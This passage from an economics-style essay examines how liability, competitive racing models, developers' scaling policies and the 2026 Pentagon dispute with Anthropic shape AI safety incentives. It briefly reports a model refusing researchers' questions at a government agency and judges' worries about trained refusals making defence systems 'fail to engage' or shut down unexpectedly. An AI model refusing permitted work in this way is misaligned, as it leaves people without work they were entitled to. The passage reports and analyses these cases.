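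Liability can also drive useful products off the market. Galasso and Luo studied medical implants in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek turned out to be harmful, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patents on implants fell by about a third compared with those on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of raw materials from most such lawsuits.

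AI has a similar supply chain, in which thousands of small companies build products on a few developers' models. When one of these companies can't pay damages, victims will seek compensation from the developer, which may respond by refusing to supply hospitals or schools. Developers could cite DuPont's experience to ask for the same immunity. But DuPont couldn't have made the jaw implant safe by changing its Teflon, whereas a developer can often change the model behaviour that caused the harm.

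## Competition between developers

Even a developer that expects to pay for harm has to consider how much profit it will lose to rivals while it takes precautions. Much of that loss comes from delay, and its size depends on how cautious the rivals are. Suppose a new model will earn $40 million a month until a competitor's model overtakes it six months from now. Two extra months of testing might cost $5 million in staff and computing, but they would also use up two of those six months, losing the developer $80 million in revenue. That $80 million is part of R in the earlier formula, the profit that safety effort loses to rivals. If the competitor also spent two extra months on testing, the developer would keep its full six months in the lead and lose little more than the $5 million.

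### Two developers and four outcomes

Suppose two developers share a market worth $240 million (all the numbers here are invented). A careful developer spends $20 million on safety. A hasty one spends nothing but can expect to pay $30 million for accidents. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is hasty, it reaches buyers sooner and takes $160 million, leaving $80 million for the other. Without a rival, either developer would choose caution, because the precautions cost less than the accidents.

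| Profit in $ million | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 130 |
| **A is hasty** | A 130, B 60 | A 90, B 90 |

Each developer earns $30 million more by being hasty, whatever the other does. Both are therefore hasty and earn $90 million each, although they would earn $100 million each if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be cautious doesn't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise whether or not the other kept it.

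Now suppose buyers pay a premium to any developer they can see is careful. Once the premium exceeds $30 million, being careful is more profitable for each developer, whatever its rival does. A premium of $25 million would change neither developer's choice, so customers can be willing to pay quite a lot for safety without making developers more careful.

Suppose instead that there is no premium, but the developers share a loss. Haste by either one risks an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, which costs each of them $50 million on average. Haste by both costs no more than haste by one, because the first accident is enough to turn the public against the industry.

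| Profit in $ million | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 100, B 100 | A 10, B 80 |
| **A is hasty** | A 80, B 10 | A 40, B 40 |

A now does best by matching B's choice, whether careful or hasty. Mutual caution has become stable, as it does whenever the shared loss exceeds $30 million, but mutual haste is stable too. If B is hasty, A suffers the backlash either way, so the size of the backlash doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when a catastrophe would hit every competitor, the risk cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. In the table this is true only when B is hasty, because if B is careful, A's choice determines whether the industry faces the risk.

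A's choice then depends on how much it trusts B. It should be careful if it thinks B is at least 60 per cent likely to be careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list trust as one of five factors that make cooperation more likely. The other four are changes to a developer's payoffs: a larger gain from mutual caution, a smaller loss when a rival doesn't reciprocate, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when everyone is hasty. In the table, making any one of these changes by $10 million lowers the trust A needs from 60 to 50 per cent.

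Buyers, courts and regulators all change these payoffs, so they can make cooperation easier even when none of them could make companies cautious on its own. Askell and colleagues add that real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward or punish a rival for what it did last time. But companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, and a company can neglect safety without deciding to.

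### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first true AI and only the winner's system matters. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

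Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are therefore safer when skill matters more than risk-taking (a high μ), when they mind losing less, and when there are fewer of them.

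The result changes if teams know more. When each team knows its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a leader with a narrow lead has to take more risk to stay ahead. To win, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, and when the leader is at Δ/e, this is no longer worth the risk.

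This table gives the chance of disaster according to their formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and any knowledge they have of capabilities all make a disaster more likely here. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

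In the *Precipice* model, teams choose their level of safety once, and no buyer or court ever judges the result, whereas people can correct early AI systems from one version to the next. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a race to stay ahead, with no finish line, and that latecomers in other industries have often done better than pioneers by learning from the pioneers' research. If being first is worth little, developers have less reason to cut safety for it. The model therefore fits today's market poorly. It fits better if developers believe that one future system will decide who wins, and that belief could make them race even if it is wrong.

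### More companies and a faster race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve its chance of building AGI first, while resources put into safety make a catastrophe less likely but delay AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

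They also find a critical number of companies above which the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five companies race for a prize worth 100, each would lose 50 if doom happened, and the probability of doom is 40 per cent. Each company can expect to gain 12 (a one-in-five chance of the prize, if doom doesn't happen) and lose 20, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one company drops out and the other four continue, the probability of doom falls only to 38 per cent. The company that left has an expected loss of 19, compared with a net expected loss of 8 if it had stayed in and kept its chance at the prize.

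The policy results depend on the same critical number. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded race, it also makes AGI more dangerous, but in a race between a few companies it can make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore help in a crowded race but do harm in a small one. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, reports that a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more cautious.

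According to the same summary, a company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much they would slow down. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work in AI development and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its models more capable. A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

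In this model a company accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the risk added up over the whole period, by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting. π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and κ measures how strongly the odds of winning it depend on finishing early. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075), the sum is about 8.3 per cent. If one rule bound all three companies, one of them would win the prize whatever the pace, and the rule's full effect on the hazard would apply to each. A delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the hazard by as little as r, or 0.25 per cent.

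| What the three companies do | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | – | 57% |
| All race, but finishing early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

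Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not intend them as predictions. Gan then fitted κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. The comparison between rows is more informative than these inputs, and it shows that one company's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule does. A small amount of restraint may even lead rivals to speed up if the prize is small compared with what every company keeps whoever wins.

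Safety work has a similar drawback. If all three companies raise the share of their computing that they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they also followed a common rule. However, the model leaves out what customers pay and what courts award, so the only pressure it includes that might slow a developer in practice is the developer's own fear of catastrophe.

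### When companies can watch each other

Self-interested companies can sometimes restrain each other without a government. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both companies' profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on λ, a summary of how dangerous racing is:

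- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and keeping pace with safety research forever isn't stable;
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace are both stable;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and constant racing is not.

When g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each company does what it expects the other to do, much as in the table with the shared loss. Faster safety research and more patient companies both make restraint easier to sustain.

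But companies have to estimate λ, just as they have to estimate the chance of harm in the earlier formula. Two companies that estimate λ at 0.4 will race even if the true value is 1.2.

Each company also needs to see what the other is doing. In practice they see each other's released models, but the most advanced models may stay internal for months. Fudenberg and Koh show that a long delay lets a company that cheats build a large lead before its rival can respond. In much of the middle range, restraint holds only if the delay is below a certain limit.

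This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes disaster more likely. The teams in Armstrong's model can't react to one another, so a leader only learns how close its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a company that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this threat deters both from speeding up. AI developers release models often and respond to one another's releases, so the case for openness seems to fit them better.

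### How competition can make systems safer

Competition also lets dissatisfied customers switch suppliers. If an assistant leaks their data, they can move to a competitor, whereas customers of a sole supplier must put up with it or do without. Askell and colleagues accept that a company able to keep competitors out would probably have less commercial reason to develop AI responsibly. This is a drawback of mergers, which the race models tend to support.

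Competition should make code more reliable, since customers mostly leave over faults they notice, but the race models are more convincing about catastrophic risks. A market could therefore produce increasingly dependable products while its developers took greater risks with the public.

Rivals also have a reason to police each other if they would all suffer from one company's accident. American nuclear operators share an organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care, has a weaker reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the nuclear body's agreement with the government's regulator, which can impose meaningful penalties. They similarly say that drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation,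 lawsuits and customers have together raised minimum standards to a level that most people accept.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is a mistake and that the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing increases the dangers to the racer, makes opponents more likely to race and may win less than people suppose. If that is right, better information about the payoffs could slow developers down without any new law. But a company that is still unconvinced can put its cautious rivals at a disadvantage.

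### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to try to make competition favour safety. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It hoped rivals would follow, and to some extent they did. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that these frameworks later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. This supports the idea of a race to the top, although a developer gives up much less by writing a framework than by pausing.

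Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" by itself. In a statement relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

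Anthropic also gives reasons other than competition. It says that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security standards without government help. Even under the old pledge, Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might relax its requirements if other developers weren't meeting similar ones.

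The argument for dropping the pledge follows the payoff tables, in which a careful developer loses profit to a hasty rival without preventing the rival's accidents. But any developer can make the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody pauses. The argument also relies on Anthropic's own judgement that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes, in which one developer stops for safety while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before finding out what it would lose by keeping it.

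Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional cooperation. It says it will aim to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong's model, too, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through four more versions and still had an appendix on competitors.

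OpenAI had earlier made its safeguards depend on those of its rivals. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

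Conditional rules of this kind can support caution, because a developer gains less from rushing if it knows that doing so will release the others from their promises. But the rules work only if each developer can tell what the others are doing, and they let a single careless company lower the standard for everyone. If each developer is 90 per cent likely to stay careful, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two developers and 53 per cent with six.

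### The calls to slow down

In 2026 people inside the industry began asking for common limits. The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 people signed it. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

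People disagree about why a company would ask for limits on itself. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that developers may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both could be true, since a rule that bound today's leading companies equally would let them be cautious with less risk of falling behind one another, and might also make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

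Rivals praised more of Amodei's plan than they matched. The news agency ANI reported that his essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This was the easiest step to match because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind. It could still be useful, because evaluators who see unreleased models could shorten the delay that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

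On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check that they work, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan, writing in November, concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

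That conclusion may be a little too strong, since the model doesn't cover how audits work in practice. An auditor who found a serious fault could delay a release, particularly if customers or officials heard about it. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it does little to help rivals judge whether to trust one another.

METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI was some progress towards outside scrutiny, although a pilot offers less assurance than ongoing evaluation. The clearest restraint on speed was OpenAI's decision to pause training without requiring rivals to pause too.

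An agreement on speed would also face a legal difficulty, because competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, which usually harms customers. American guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting after weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, and Gan thinks limits on the pace of research differ enough from price-fixing to deserve separate treatment. Even the signatories' regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A law could impose a common pace without requiring rivals to agree on one. The accord mentions that it could be turned into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

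## Military and government buyers

Only a government could legally require AI developers to move at a common pace, but governments also buy AI, some of it for their armed forces. Like a bank, an army can't use a system that breaks down, leaks secrets or misreads instructions. But armies and banks differ in whom their purchases may harm, how much outsiders can learn about those purchases, and what they can do to a supplier that refuses their requests.

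When a hospital's AI fails, it harms the hospital's own patients, who can complain, leave or sue. Most of the people a weapon is meant to hurt live abroad. They buy nothing from the developer, can't vote against the politicians who ordered the attack, and seldom get a hearing in the attacker's courts. People under domestic surveillance may be voters, but they can't object to a programme they don't know about.

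Secrecy can hide a model's behavior from its developer too. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks its Claude models to do and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. If Claude misidentified a target, Anthropic might never find out, and the next model could make the same mistake.

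The government also sets the liability rules for its suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from lawsuits over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker had warned the government of dangers that only the maker knew about. In the formula, this protection brings q, the chance of paying for harm, close to zero. The warning requirement gives contractors a reason to disclose dangers, but only to the government.

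The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons. Senior officials must review some of them, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. A developer that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore accepts limits that its customer can loosen later.

### The safety that armies pay for

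Armed forces have strong reasons to want predictable machines. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries worked largely automatically, and a Pentagon advisory panel later recommended more human oversight of them. The deaths of American and allied airmen were reason enough for this, without a customer survey or lawsuit.

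The political scientist Peter Feaver described the standard for nuclear weapons as "always/never", meaning that they must always work when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. Military buyers want both from AI systems. A system would violate "never" by hitting the wrong target and "always" by refusing an order it judged wrong. Armies accept some refusal from soldiers, who have a legal duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, but they have shown little interest in buying software designed to do the same.

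Military demand changed Claude before there was any dispute over it. The commercial version has three protections: training that makes it follow human values more reliably, safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that the Pentagon has used since March 2025, has only a limited monitor, which can't intervene and records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

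This is much milder than the disturbing military AIs that Hall and Caplan predicted. Still, a developer known for caution had loosened its restraints for this customer, whose feedback on Claude's performance was entirely positive.

### Anthropic's two refusals

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the department adopt AI. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department-wide platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

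Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Even a purely self-interested army should care about reliability. For surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate. The surveillance refusal is a better test of benevolence, because a surveillance system could work perfectly for its buyer and still harm the public.

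On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (as the Trump administration calls the secretary of defense), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

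Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade companies that do business with the military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones.

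According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had agreed to principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, although the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes. Amodei told his staff that the promised protections were "safety theater", but he wasn't a neutral critic, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. Still, a few days later Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced additional wording against the surveillance of Americans.

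Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could buy, as the race models would predict. The added wording suggests that public pressure can change the terms of a military contract, but it is much harder for the public to check whether the parties follow them.

### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order and one of the designations on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The United States was by then fighting Iran, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court called the risk of financial harm to one company "relatively contained" compared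 with letting judges manage military procurement during a war.

The final rulings also went opposite ways.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
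| Result | Struck down this designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Upheld the other designation |

Judge Lin found the official explanation hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands and, according to Mondaq (2026), that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, and said it could choose another supplier.

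The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters more for how developers build their systems. The court accepted that Anthropic couldn't alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. But Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the majority thought Claude's training could by itself constrain military operations. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that he also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

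The court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to be a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice, but the appeals court did not require any, because it read the law as treating an unreliable supplier as a risk whatever its intentions.

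Katsas worried at a hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is unpredictable, including those of the suppliers who replaced Anthropic. Anthropic differed from those suppliers by insisting on two limits. If the ruling stands, a refusal trained into a model to protect strangers can count as a security defect, which gives developers with military customers a reason to train it out.

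The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of something soldiers depend on. A commander does need to know before a battle what a system will refuse to do, and it is uncomfortable in a democracy for a private company to set limits on the armed forces. Both points support buying from another supplier, which nobody disputed the Pentagon could do, but they don't justify making an aircraft manufacturer stop using Claude in its payroll department.

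In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

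The California injunction is permanent, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports no further action in that case. So at the start of December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts but could not stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. A company can afford to give up that much for a principle or for its reputation.

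The designation threatened far more. Anthropic told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it expressing fear or confusion, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Mondaq describes contractors rebuilding their software around other models while Anthropic's rivals promoted their own models for military use.

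In the formula, R includes the profit from orders a developer refuses. A private customer that takes its business elsewhere can't make R much larger than its own order, but the state can, because it can frighten away other customers. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the annual value of the contract. This power is perhaps the most important difference between a military buyer and any other, and the law only partly limited it at the end of 2026.

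Consumers rewarded the refusal. TechCrunch published figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. US downloads of Claude roughly doubled in two days, rising 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

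The 295 per cent figure compares two days, and someone who removes an app hasn't necessarily cancelled a subscription. Organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed more than 1.5 million participants in the first few days, but their count included people who had only signed a pledge or shared the campaign. Even if all 1.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI had just announced.

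The effect lasted longer than a weekend. At the end of March, TechCrunch reported that Claude had gained paying customers at a record rate into early March, based on card payments tracked by the data firm Indagari. ChatGPT was still larger and also growing. Anthropic had also run advertisements during the Super Bowl in February and released popular new tools, so it is unclear how many of the later subscribers came because of the Pentagon.

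At $20 a month, about 420,000 extra subscribers would replace the contract, and Anthropic may well have gained that many. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million, far more than the boycott could plausibly bring in. Consumers could therefore make up the revenue from a refused contract, but not the losses if a government were determined to punish the developer.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing anyway. The company reported an annualised figure of more than $30 billion in April, and Reuters, citing one source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for their stock market debut on 19 November, and they closed that day at $97.17, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Anthropic's own estimate that it lost billions could still be accurate, since sales might otherwise have grown faster.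 Most of the growth came from businesses that wanted Claude for programming and similar work, and their spending meant Anthropic could afford the refusal whether or not they approved of it.

Anthropic was also unusually hard to do without. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had failed. In May Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. On 20 November he still described Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of uses than the two in the court record.

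The same ultimatum would probably have worked on a smaller developer that got half its revenue from defence contractors and whose model was no better than three others, and the public might never have heard of it. The dispute shows that a rich developer with a product the government wants can refuse two uses and survive, but it is weak evidence about how often other developers agree to such demands.

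### Google's weapons pledge

Google faced a similar choice in 2018, under pressure from its own staff. It was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

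Google's employees had power because AI researchers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere. Google's Maven contract was also small compared with its parent company's annual revenue of about $137 billion. According to emails obtained by journalists, the contract was worth $15 million initially, perhaps rising to $250 million a year. Other companies, notably Palantir, took over the work, and Maven grew into one of the Pentagon's main AI programmes.

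Google's position then shifted in stages. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees over protests against a contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In a post, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google still promised in the revised principles to respect international law and human rights. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, Google's Gemini was the first model on it.

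Google dropped the pledge in less than seven years, though no court or legislature required it to. By then, keeping the pledge meant giving up larger contracts, and years of layoffs across the industry had probably made employees more cautious. Anthropic's refusal has had much less time to weaken. Discouragingly, the Pentagon responded to both companies' refusals by turning to other suppliers.

### The landmine ban as a test of stigma

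Pressure on individual companies fails if another supplier is always available. A ban that covers all states would avoid this problem, if public disgust is strong enough to sustain it. Anti-personnel landmines are a good test. They are crude autonomous weapons, because a mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone deciding to kill that person. Most of the victims are civilians, many of them hurt years after the fighting ends.

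A campaign by charities, survivors and sympathetic governments produced the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which forbids members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states have joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have not joined. The stigma seems to have influenced some countries that didn't join. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and used them in war only once in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

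Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led five countries that border Russia to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine, also a member, declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and states can't withdraw from it during a war.

A stigma against a weapon can seem strong for decades and then fail because a government thinks war has become more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks mines would prevent $5 billion of damage in an invasion, and that leaving the treaty would lose it foreign goodwill worth $20 million a year. If it puts the chance of invasion at 1 in 1,000 a year, mines are worth $5 million a year to it, so it stays. At 1 in 100, they are worth $50 million a year, so it leaves. Its decision changes at 1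 in 250, even though the weapon and what it does to victims are the same.

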